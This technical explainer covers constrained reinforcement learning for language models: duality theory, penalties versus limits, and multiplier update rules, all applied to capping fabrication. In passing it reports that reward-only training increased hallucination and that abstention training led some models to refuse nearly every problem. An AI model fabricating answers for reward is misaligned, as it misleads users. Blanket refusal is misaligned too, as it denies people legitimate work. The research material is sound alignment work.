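With one limit, the search is over a single number, λ. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and D(λ) is the value of the highest line at each λ. This makes D convex, so it has no false minima where the search could get stuck.

The table gives L for three policies in the broken-document example.

| Answers from broken documents | Success | Fabrication | L at λ = 3 | L at λ = 4 | L at λ = 5 |
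|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| One in five | 54% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Always | 70% | 6% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The highest values in the three λ columns are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.55, so the lowest upper bound is 0.54, at λ = 4. This equals the highest success rate attainable at a 2% limit. If the agent could not randomize, it could reach at most 0.50 within the limit, while the dual problem would still give 0.54. The difference of 0.04 is called a duality gap.

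The multiplier of 4 also means that allowing one more percentage point of fabrication would add four points of task success, so a limit of 3% would permit 58% success. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) similarly describes the multiplier, or dual variable, as the sensitivity of the objective to changes in the thresholds. If the limit were above 6%, the agent could always answer without reaching it, and the multiplier would be zero.

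The multiplier therefore directly measures how much a limit reduces capability. For an agent that can earn full reward without fabricating, as is possible on the tool-use tasks that Yin and colleagues trained and tested on, the correct multiplier is zero. A large multiplier at the optimum would mean that earning reward and limiting fabrication conflict for that agent on those prompts. Training that stops short of the optimum may end with a large multiplier for other reasons.

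At the right multiplier, λ = 4, the three policies in the table have the same L, so a program that maximizes L could return any of them, including the agent that fabricates on 6% of prompts. Language-model training usually breaks such ties by subtracting β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the best policy for a fixed multiplier when each response counts as one action. The probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of (reward − λ × cost)/β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

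Suppose the reference model answers from half of the broken documents and β is 0.1. The formula then gives an answering probability of 88% at λ = 3, the desired 20% at about λ = 4.7, and 12% at λ = 5. The fabrication rate now changes smoothly with the multiplier, and each value of λ has exactly one best policy.

### When the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the dual problem gives exactly the best reward attainable within the limits, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. Their result covers continuous states and actions. To prove this, they take the best policy under each of any two limits and average the two policies' occupancy measures. Some policy has that average as its own occupancy measure, and it meets the averaged limit and earns the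 averaged reward. The trade-off curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and a standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero.

Slater's condition requires that some agent have a fabrication rate strictly below the limit. A limit of 2% of prompts meets this condition because an agent that declines everything has a rate of 0%, but a limit of zero doesn't, since no rate is below zero. With a limit of 10% of answers, an agent that declines everything is exactly at the limit, so the condition requires an agent that sometimes answers and fabricates in fewer than 10% of those answers.

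More room below the limit also keeps the multiplier small. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a bound that can be calculated from any policy strictly within the limit. The optimal multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up, compared with the best one, divided by its distance below the limit. The agent that never answers from broken documents gives up 0.04 of reward and is 0.01 below the limit, so the multiplier is at most 4, which is its actual value. If the only known policy within the limit declined everything, the bound would be 0.54/0.02, or 27, leaving a much wider range to search.

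Duality is easier to prove when each response is a single action. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that the objective is then concave in the response probabilities and the expected cost is linear in them, so standard results apply without occupancy measures. For agents that make several tool calls, the proof needs the longer argument through occupancy measures.

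The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. If a tool's failure rate could lie anywhere in a range and the limit had to hold in the worst case, the duality gap could reappear. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. The gap can arise because averaging occupancies works only if both policies face the same environment, and the worst environment may differ between policies.

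### What changes with a neural network

The theorem assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to actions in every state. A language model has a fixed number of parameters and cannot represent every such policy. Averaging the parameters of two models also doesn't generally produce a model with their average behavior, so the argument from convexity fails.

Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in terms of how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the dual problem's value falls short of the ideal by at most an amount proportional to ε. The bound is larger when the multiplier is large or γ is close to 1, because small errors early in an episode lead the agent into different states later. They illustrated this with a simulated agent that had to cross one of two bridges to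 reach a goal and had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they made the agent treat large blocks of positions as the same state, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

Chen, Pham and colleagues derive a similar bound for language models. Here V is the best reward that a single network can reach within the limits, and D is the value of the dual problem:

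0 ≤ D − V ≤ (β + B + Bλ) ν

B is the largest absolute value that a reward, or a constraint score minus its threshold, can take. The parameterization gap ν measures how closely the network can match any policy's response probabilities and its KL divergence from the reference model. If there are several limits, λ is the sum of their multipliers, calculated for slightly stricter limits than the stated ones.

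With a 2% limit on fabrication and a reward of 0 or 1, B is 1. If λ is 4, β is negligible and ν is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05, or five percentage points of task success. The theorem also requires some network to satisfy the limit with a margin greater than B × ν. Because a fabrication rate can't be negative, the margin can't exceed 0.02, so the bound applies only if ν is under 0.02.

That assumption is demanding because the set of all policies includes one that answers every factual question correctly, and no existing network comes within 2% of it. Chen, Pham and colleagues assume that a suitable ν exists but do not estimate it. The bound explains why a gap should shrink as networks become more expressive, but it gives no reliable figure for an actual model.

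The ideal trade-off curve can be the wrong one to consider because it includes the policy that knows everything. On factual questions, it would allow 100% success with no fabrication. The relevant curve for a developer includes only policies the network can represent, and capability training matters because it can bring the model closer to that curve. If a subtle feature of the broken documents revealed which ones lacked the answer, an agent that learned to recognize it could reach 70% success while still fabricating on only 1% of prompts. An agent that could not recognize the feature would not achieve this with any choice of multiplier.

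A developer could restore convexity by deploying two trained models and choosing between them at random for each episode. The pairs of reward and cost that such mixtures can achieve form a convex set, however limited the networks are. The dual value is the reward the best mixture would achieve within the limit, so the duality gap is the reward lost by using a single network.

### What zero gap leaves open

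A limit can be unattainable even when the duality gap is zero. Zadorojniy and Shwartz note that for some starting conditions, no policy may satisfy the constraints. This can happen with a fabrication limit even though an agent can always decline to answer, because the training program measures fabrication only by the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of all responses, including refusals, no agent can bring the measured rate down to 2%. The multiplier would then keep rising as long as training continued.

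Even when the gap is zero, training may not find the best policy. Calculating D(λ) requires the best policy for each multiplier, but reinforcement learning finds only a good one. Paternain and colleagues assume that this policy comes within some fixed amount of the best, and the error carries over into their final guarantee. In their bridge example, the gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best path exactly, but shrank more slowly when they instead took a single step of policy training per multiplier update.

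Alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier can also fail to converge. Li and colleagues give a simple problem, with no KL term, in which the policy and multiplier circle the solution and move farther from it with every step. Standard guarantees often apply to the average of all the policies from training, but a developer normally deploys the last one.

The theorem also doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training passes through. The algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyze starts with a multiplier of zero, so its first round of training pursues task reward alone. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, this kind of training increased hallucination in a language model. The multiplier starts to rise only after the measured cost exceeds the limit.

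## Is a constraint more than a penalty with a self-adjusting weight?

At each training step, a method that adjusts a multiplier subtracts a weight times the cost from the reward, just as a fixed penalty does. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a fixed penalty as the special case in which the weight never changes. At least in theory, a constraint cannot achieve a better trade-off between success and fabrication than the best choice of penalty. But it can keep the fabrication rate at the limit while training changes the model's knowledge, whereas a fixed penalty generally lets the rate drift.

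### The case for equivalence

Suppose a developer knew the optimal multiplier in advance and used it as a fixed penalty weight. Because the duality gap is zero, the best penalized score plus the constant λd would equal the best reward attainable within the limit. Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits produce the same set of best trade-offs. In the earlier broken-document example, a limit of 2% of prompts and a penalty of 4 per fabrication both give a best score of 0.54.

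A limit and a weight are two ways of choosing a point on the trade-off curve between fabrication and task success. A constraint therefore cannot move the curve, which depends on what the model can do. If no policy that fabricates on 2% of prompts succeeds on more than 54%, no method of enforcing the 2% limit will reach 55% success.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) makes practical use of the equivalence. It uses the constraint only to find the best multipliers, by optimizing an explicit dual function, and then trains the language model in the ordinary way with those multipliers as fixed weights.

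### Two problems that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues argue that the equivalence often fails in deep learning, and illustrate this with a one-variable problem. The goal is to find the angle x between 0° and 90° that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest angle the limit allows. For a limit of 0.5, that is 30°, where cos x is 0.866.

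With a fixed penalty c, the problem is to minimize cos x + c sin x. This sum falls toward both ends of the range, so its minimum is always at one of them. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where the sine is 0 but the cosine is at its maximum. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives 30°, not even the correct multiplier of about 0.58.

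Randomizing would improve on 0.866, because choosing 0° or 90° with equal probability makes the average sine and the average cosine both 0.5. The example therefore shows a problem with single neural networks and doesn't contradict the theorem for ideal policies. Simple multiplier updates also fail on it, because they oscillate or stop at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues reached the correct angle only after damping the updates.

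*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that remains difficult even when the agent can randomize. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

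Now suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and w for each step at a site. If w is below 1, it returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two sites. If w is above 1, it settles at one site and never leaves. If w is exactly 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal, so the reward does not favor the right one. Giving the two sites different weights does not help.

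### Equal scores, different policies

The theorem guarantees that the penalized and constrained problems have the same best value, but not necessarily the same solutions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem also maximizes the penalized score at the optimal multiplier. Other policies may maximize it too, including some that exceed the limit, such as the broken-document agent that fabricates on 6% of prompts.

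Such ties are common because a constrained problem often requires a randomized policy, while an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that does not randomize. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob will choose each move a third of the time, every strategy gives her the same expected result. She should still choose at random, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit any other strategy of hers.

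In the same way, the right policy is one whose score can't be lowered by changing the multiplier. The agent that fabricates on 6% of prompts fails this test, because raising the multiplier from 4 to 5 lowers its score from 0.54 to 0.50. The agent that fabricates on exactly 2% scores 0.54 at any multiplier.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to update the multipliers after training. Their agent learns a policy for every value of the multipliers. During use, the multiplier for a requirement rises while the agent falls short of it, so the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time. Using this method to control fabrication would require a judge that could count fabrications during use, when the correct answer is often unknown.

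Ties matter less for language models because the KL term in their training usually breaks them. A suitable fixed weight can then exist, as in the broken-document example, but the developer still has to find it, and it may not stay suitable for long.

### The cost of finding the weight

Paternain and colleagues note that there is no simple relationship between a penalty's weight and the resulting level of the penalized quantity, so developers usually set the weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier that was allowed to use at most half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of them active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Narrowing the range took five more training runs, ending at a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% active.

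In a second experiment, a simple classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights gave averages of at most 54%, and the six largest gave at least 75%. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight that met the requirement.

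In all 15 of those runs, the multiplier ended at about 1.83, between two of the penalty weights Ramirez and colleagues had tried, 1 and 2.15. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable penalty. The experiment therefore shows only that the right weight is harder to find than a workable step size. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the running time in this experiment and under 2% in the image experiment. Neither experiment involved a language model, for which seven training runs would be far more expensive.

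Their other argument is that a constraint makes developers more accountable. Outsiders can check a developer's claim that a model fabricates on at most 2% of prompts, but a penalty weight of 4 doesn't specify a fabrication rate. Lowering the weight to 3 can pass for routine tuning even if it lets the model fabricate more, whereas raising a limit from 2% to 3% plainly allows more fabrication. This is a good reason to publish a target, but a weaker reason to prefer a particular training method, because a developer could announce a 2% limit, tune a fixed penalty until the model meets it, and publish the measured rate.

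### What happens when the model learns more

The practical difference is clearest when the model improves during training. Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As with the scoring rule behind *AA-Omniscience*, answering has a positive expected score when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold t = w/(1 + w).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same relation in reverse. It proposes that evaluations state a confidence threshold in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. (Its text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.)

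Now suppose the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a large set of questions. As shares of all questions, its answers are:

- right: (1 − t²)/2
- wrong: (1 − t)²/2

With a limit of wrong answers on 2% of questions, the threshold is 0.8 and the weight is 4. The model answers 18% of questions correctly and declines 80%.

Training then teaches the model more, so that high chances become more common and low ones rarer. Let the density of p, which was the same everywhere before, now be 2p. The average chance of being right rises from one half to two thirds, and the shares become:

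- right: 2(1 − t³)/3
- wrong: 1/3 − t² + 2t³/3

| Model | Weight | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 0.80 | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| After training, same weight | 4 | 0.80 | 32.5% | 3.5% | 64% |
| After training, 2% limit | 5.7 | 0.85 | 25.6% | 2% | 72.4% |

With the weight fixed at 4, the model is as cautious as before, but its wrong answers rise to 3.5% of questions because more questions now clear the 80% threshold and the model gets some of those wrong. Under the constraint, the multiplier rises to about 5.7, and the model starts to decline questions it has an 80% to 85% chance of getting right.

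The fixed weight raises the share of right answers by 14.5 percentage points. About 7.6 of those points come from improvements in the model's knowledge, and they remain when the 2% limit applies. The other 7 or so come from answering more questions, which also adds 1.5 points of wrong answers. The constraint removes both of these increases.

Training can also raise the success rate without teaching the model anything. If the original model earned 1 for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, it would answer every question and get 50% right and 50% wrong. Its success rate would rise from 18% to 50%, but a 2% limit would bring it back to 18%, because the limit removes gains from answering more often while preserving gains from knowing more.

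A model that gets better at telling which of its answers are right counts as knowing more. If the original model could do this perfectly, it could answer half the questions correctly and decline the rest, making no errors.

A fixed weight is sometimes the better policy. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model trained with the fixed weight is more useful. Its right answers minus four times its wrong ones come to 18.7 points, compared with 17.6 under the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit such preferences, and reserve constraints for requirements a developer must meet. The comparison also depends on how the error rate is measured. As a share of answers, errors fall only from 10% to 9.6% under the fixed weight, but to 7.3% under the constraint.

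The calculation also assumes that the model acts on its true chance of being right. A scoring rule gives the model an incentive to do so, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule does not ensure that the model's estimate of that chance is accurate.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning with this kind of reward led the model to either answer or decline nearly every problem, depending on the penalty. The problems had numerical answers, and the model could reply that it did not know. At its starting accuracy of about 70%, the break-even penalty, at which answering everything and declining everything would score the same, was 2.34. After training with penalties below break-even, the model declined at most 3% of 500 held-out problems, even when the penalty was 80% of the break-even value. At four times break-even, it declined at least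 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times break-even, it discriminated slightly, declining 11% of the harder problems and 1% of the rest.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. The same parameters decide whether to answer many different prompts, so pressure to decline the hard ones spreads to the easy ones. In the model the paper analyzes, the KL term that should prevent this weakens as the collapse proceeds. A policy that could set its probabilities for each prompt separately would not collapse. An automatically adjusted weight acts on the same shared parameters, so it may also push a model from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything, without settling in between.

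A weight can adjust itself without enforcing a limit. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It replaces the 0 with a reward that falls from 1 when all of the model's attempts at the question fail to −1 when they all succeed. As before, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The new reward strengthens the training signal on very easy and very hard questions, but it includes no target for the share of wrong answers.

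### Why preference pairs contain no rate

Preference training specifies even less about the rate than a penalty does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of human choices. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B is:

σ(r(A) − r(B))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences.

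An older approach fits a reward model to the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to raise that reward without moving too far from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. With a KL term of strength β, the best policy π and the reference policy π_ref determine the reward:

r = β log(π/π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that training can minimize directly:

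−log σ(β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)])

Each update is larger when the model's implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order.

This loss does not set a fabrication rate. Suppose a user asks for the time and the model has three possible responses. It can admit that it cannot look up the time, or it can make either of two invented clock calls. The training pair compares the admission with the first invented call.

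| Trained model | Honest admission | First invented call | Second invented call | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 72% | 18% | 10% | 28% |

Both models are four times as likely to write the admission as the first invented call, so they have the same DPO loss on this pair, even though Model A fabricates more than twice as often as Model B. More pairs would cover more of the possible invented calls, but a real model can write an enormous number of them.

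Even if the preference pairs covered every response, they would not set a limit on the fabrication rate. When the honest response is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as that response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The final fabrication rate then depends on β, the number of training steps and how well the training generalizes.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in cost models that learn harmfulness from pairs of responses. Even when both responses are harmless, the comparison pushes the cost of one above the cost of the other. Five responses provide ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, and in the paper's example the comparisons push a harmless response into the unsafe range. A limit on fabrication likewise needs a judge that decides whether each response is a fabrication, because a ranking doesn't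 show where fabrication begins.

### Charging only for the excess

Some penalties include the limit in the formula while keeping the weight fixed. They charge only for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximize R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d)

Below the limit, fabrication costs nothing. Above it, each additional fabrication costs κ. In the broken-document example, the scores with a 2% limit are:

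| Answers from broken documents | Fabrication | Score at κ = 3 | Score at κ = 5 | Score at κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One in five | 2% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Always | 6% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Any κ above 4 makes answering from one in five broken documents the best policy. An ordinary penalty of 5 would favor an agent that never answers from them, because it also penalizes fabrications within the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a large enough finite κ gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. Penalties with this property are called exact. The threshold for κ is the largest multiplier, which is 4 here.

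An exact penalty also solves the cosine problem. If the penalty is κ times the amount by which the sine exceeds 0.5, any κ above about 1.73 makes 30° the best angle. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

The weight still has to be high enough as the model improves. In the abstention example, the necessary value rises from 4 to about 5.7 during training. A κ of 10 would hold wrong answers at 2% throughout, but a κ of 5, which was enough at the start, would let them rise to about 2.5%.

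The sharp corner at the limit is essential. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually have the same solution as the constrained problem only as their weight approaches infinity. In the broken-document example, a squared penalty would leave fabrication at 4% with a weight of 100 and at 2.2% with a weight of 1,000.

*CSPO* warns that very large weights make updates noisier and policies too cautious. Zhang and colleagues show that the error in their approximation can grow with the weight, κ, because each update relies on data from the previous policy. Their algorithm therefore raises κ gradually up to a cap. However, they found that one fixed value generally worked well across their simulated control tasks once they had put rewards and costs on a common scale.

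Pandit and colleagues use an exact penalty to train a language model to avoid harmful responses. They guarantee a bound on how far the best penalized policy can go over the limit. That policy must score at least as well as the best policy within the limit, so its penalty cannot exceed the reward it gains by going over. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight is κ, the excess is at most 1/κ. Guaranteeing that a rate limited to 2% never exceeds 2.5% would take a κ of 200, even where 4 or 5 would be enough. In practice they chose a moderate weight by trial, so the guarantee is much looser for the models they trained. It also assumes that training finds the best penalized policy.

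Human evaluators compared Pandit and colleagues' model on 1,172 prompts with one trained using Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that adjusts a multiplier. With ties counted as half a win, Pandit and colleagues' model won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. But they had replaced both the cost model and the multiplier, so the result does not show which change helped.

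## How do primal-dual methods train a language model?

A primal-dual method trains a language model much as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but also adjusts the multiplier after each batch of responses. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.

### One training step

With a limit of 2% on fabrication, a single step goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes several responses to each, for example 16 responses to each of 16 prompts.
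2. A reward function scores every response for task success. A judge gives it a cost of 1 if it contains a fabrication and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program averages the 256 costs to estimate the fabrication rate.
4. It updates the model to make responses more probable if their reward minus multiplier × cost is high.
5. It raises the multiplier if the estimated rate is above 2% and lowers it if the rate is below 2%.

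The simplest rule for changing the multiplier is:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + η × (estimated rate − limit))

The learning rate η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The table shows three steps with invented batches, a starting multiplier of 1 and η = 10.

| Step | Multiplier during the step | Fabrications in 256 responses | Estimated rate | Score of a fabrication that earns the reward | Multiplier afterwards |
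|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13 | 5.1% | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 8 | 3.1% | −0.31 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 3 | 1.2% | −0.42 | 1.34 |

In the first step, a fabrication that passes as a success scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a refusal, so training favors neither. The fabrication rate is about 3.1 percentage points over the limit, which adds 0.31 to the multiplier. From then on, the same fabrication scores worse than a refusal. In the third step, the rate drops below 2%, and the multiplier starts to fall.

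Liu and colleagues' algorithms train the policy on human comparisons between pairs of responses, but updating the multiplier still requires people to label individual responses as harmful or harmless.

### The robotics ancestor

Current practice closely follows an algorithm for simulated robots. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained the policy on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, which lets almost any reinforcement learning algorithm do the policy update. RCPO learns three things at different speeds: the critic (a second network that predicts future scores) fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. GRPO has no critic, so only the policy and the multiplier remain.

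The multiplier has to change slowly so that the policy can adapt to each value before it shifts much. In the robot experiments, the policy's learning rate was 0.0003 and the multiplier's was 0.0000005. Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, but they had to assume that training never gets stuck at a policy that breaks the limit but can't be improved by any small change.

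"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, RCPO, on six robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque. With RCPO, final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% and was slightly over the limit for three robots. Fixed penalties gave much less predictable results. With a penalty weight of 0.1, one robot used 32.8% torque, while another used only 13.9% and earned a reward of −0.4. With RCPO, that second robot earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque.

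### How noisy the estimated rate is

If a model fabricates on a share *p* of prompts and the judge checks *n* independent responses, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 2% and 256 responses, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly half the limit. A model exactly at the limit would produce eight or more fabrications in about one batch in seven, and three or fewer in about one batch in four. The second and third batches in the table could easily have come from models with the same fabrication rate.

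Responses to the same prompt are also often similar. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never leads to fabrication, 256 responses give no more information than 16 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.5 points. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, trained language models on larger batches, with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. At a 2% fabrication rate, the standard error for a batch of that size would be 0.3 points if the responses were independent and 1.2 points in the extreme case.

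A lower learning rate η for the multiplier averages out some of this noise, but it also delays the response to a real problem. With η at 10, a typical chance error moves the multiplier by 0.09, and if the model fabricates on 5% of prompts, the multiplier rises by 1 in three or four steps. With η at 1, the same error moves it by only 0.009, but the same rise takes 33 steps.

GRPO poses a further difficulty because it compares responses only with others to the same prompt. The cost can affect the policy update only when some responses in a group fabricate and others don't. At a 2% fabrication rate, 72% of groups of 16 independent responses contain no fabrication, so the cost has no effect in those groups, however large the multiplier is.

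### Four ways to update the multiplier

The rule in the example is called projected gradient descent. The excess over the limit gives the direction of the update, and the projection keeps the multiplier from going below zero. Liu and colleagues also cap the multiplier at a value calculated from how far some known policy stays inside the limit. The cap keeps the multiplier from growing indefinitely, but if it is too low, the multiplier gets stuck there and works like a fixed penalty.

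The table applies four rules to the same three batches, again starting from equal weights on reward and cost.

| Rule | After the 5.1% batch | After the 3.1% batch | After the 1.2% batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 1.31 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Multiplicative | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Softmax-normalized (weights on cost and reward) | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| Proportional-integral | 1.92 | 1.65 | 1.17 |

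A multiplicative rule scales the multiplier by exp(η × excess), so each change is proportional to the multiplier's current size. This helps when the developer doesn't know whether the right value is nearer 0.01 or 100. After the first batch, the projected rule would raise a multiplier of 100 to 100.3, while the multiplicative rule would raise it to 136. However, the multiplier can shrink to almost zero if the fabrication rate stays below the limit for a long time, and it then recovers slowly.

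Softmax normalization deals with multipliers that grow too large. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the reward and each cost an adjustable number *z* and calculated each cost's weight as:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z_R) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The reward gets the remaining weight, so the weights always sum to 1. Adding the excess to a cost's *z* changes the ratio of cost weight to reward weight in the same way as the multiplicative rule, but no weight can exceed 1.

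Roy and colleagues tested this by giving a simulated game character an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and later replacing it with a feasible one. Without normalization, the multiplier kept growing until learning broke down and performance collapsed, whereas training with normalization stayed stable. A fabrication limit could cause the same problem if a judge's false alarms made the limit impossible to meet.

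But normalization also means a persistent violation takes weight away from the task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the character learned to obey them all but failed to reach its goal, like an agent that avoids fabrication by refusing everything. They solved this by adding a success constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Learning was fastest when that constraint's weight could also apply to the reward. The success target has to be attainable, though, or it will compete with the other limits indefinitely.

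The fourth rule comes from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the projected rule is a form of integral control, meaning that it reacts to the accumulated history of past excesses. They added two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase in cost)

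The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and shrinks as the excess shrinks. With K_I = 10 and K_P = 20, as in the table, the multiplier jumps to 1.92 after the first batch and falls after the second, when the rate is still too high but improving. The projected rule is still raising the multiplier at that point, which is why it overshoots.

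The derivative term can act before the rate exceeds the limit. If the rate climbs from 1.0% to 1.8% in one step and K_D is 20, the term adds 0.16 to the multiplier. It ignores decreases, so it never pushes the rate back up. The accumulated term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero when the rate settles at the limit, and the multiplier usually has to stay above zero there.

The faster terms also react more to noise. With K_P at 20, a chance error of 0.9 percentage points in the rate moves the multiplier by about 0.18, twice as much as the projected rule would. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the inputs to both new terms. On Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards, the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of learning rates while keeping rewards high.

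Another group could not reproduce the advantage of PID control. Their paper, *Saute RL* (2022), introduced a method that aims to keep cost within its limit in almost every episode. It also compared PID control with the ordinary multiplier rule and found no significant difference, even after extensive tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and 64 without it.

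### Restricting the policy step instead

All four rules rely on later updates to correct a policy that breaks the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to choose each update so that the new policy stays within it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, find the next policy π from the current policy πₖ by solving a small constrained problem:

maximize the estimated gain in reward, subject to

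- C(πₖ) + estimated change in cost ≤ d
- average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ δ

The estimates come from the current policy's responses, so they are reliable only for similar policies. The second condition keeps the new policy within this "trust region". CPO approximates the changes in reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, which makes the problem easy to solve. It then shortens the step if the sampled estimates still break a condition. When no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce cost. It calculates its multipliers from scratch at each update, so they can't lag behind the policy.

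Achiam and colleagues proved that if CPO solved this problem exactly, the new policy's cost could exceed the limit by at most:

√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected difference in cost, in any state, between the new policy's actions and the old policy's. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. Even an ε of 0.01 would allow an excess of 14, which puts no limit on a rate that can't be above 1. But if a whole response counts as one action, γ can be zero and the excess disappears, because changing the policy doesn't change which prompts arrive. Errors from sampling and from the straight-line approximation would remain.

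In experiments with simulated robots and very small networks, CPO kept the constrained quantity close to its limit throughout training. A primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but sometimes broke it along the way. In one case, it roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when a four-legged robot learned to run. Running required a higher multiplier, and the update rule didn't raise it quickly enough. The same problem could occur during capability training if a language model suddenly learns a way to fabricate that increases its reward. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the simpler simulated tasks, but it could substantially reduce the reward.

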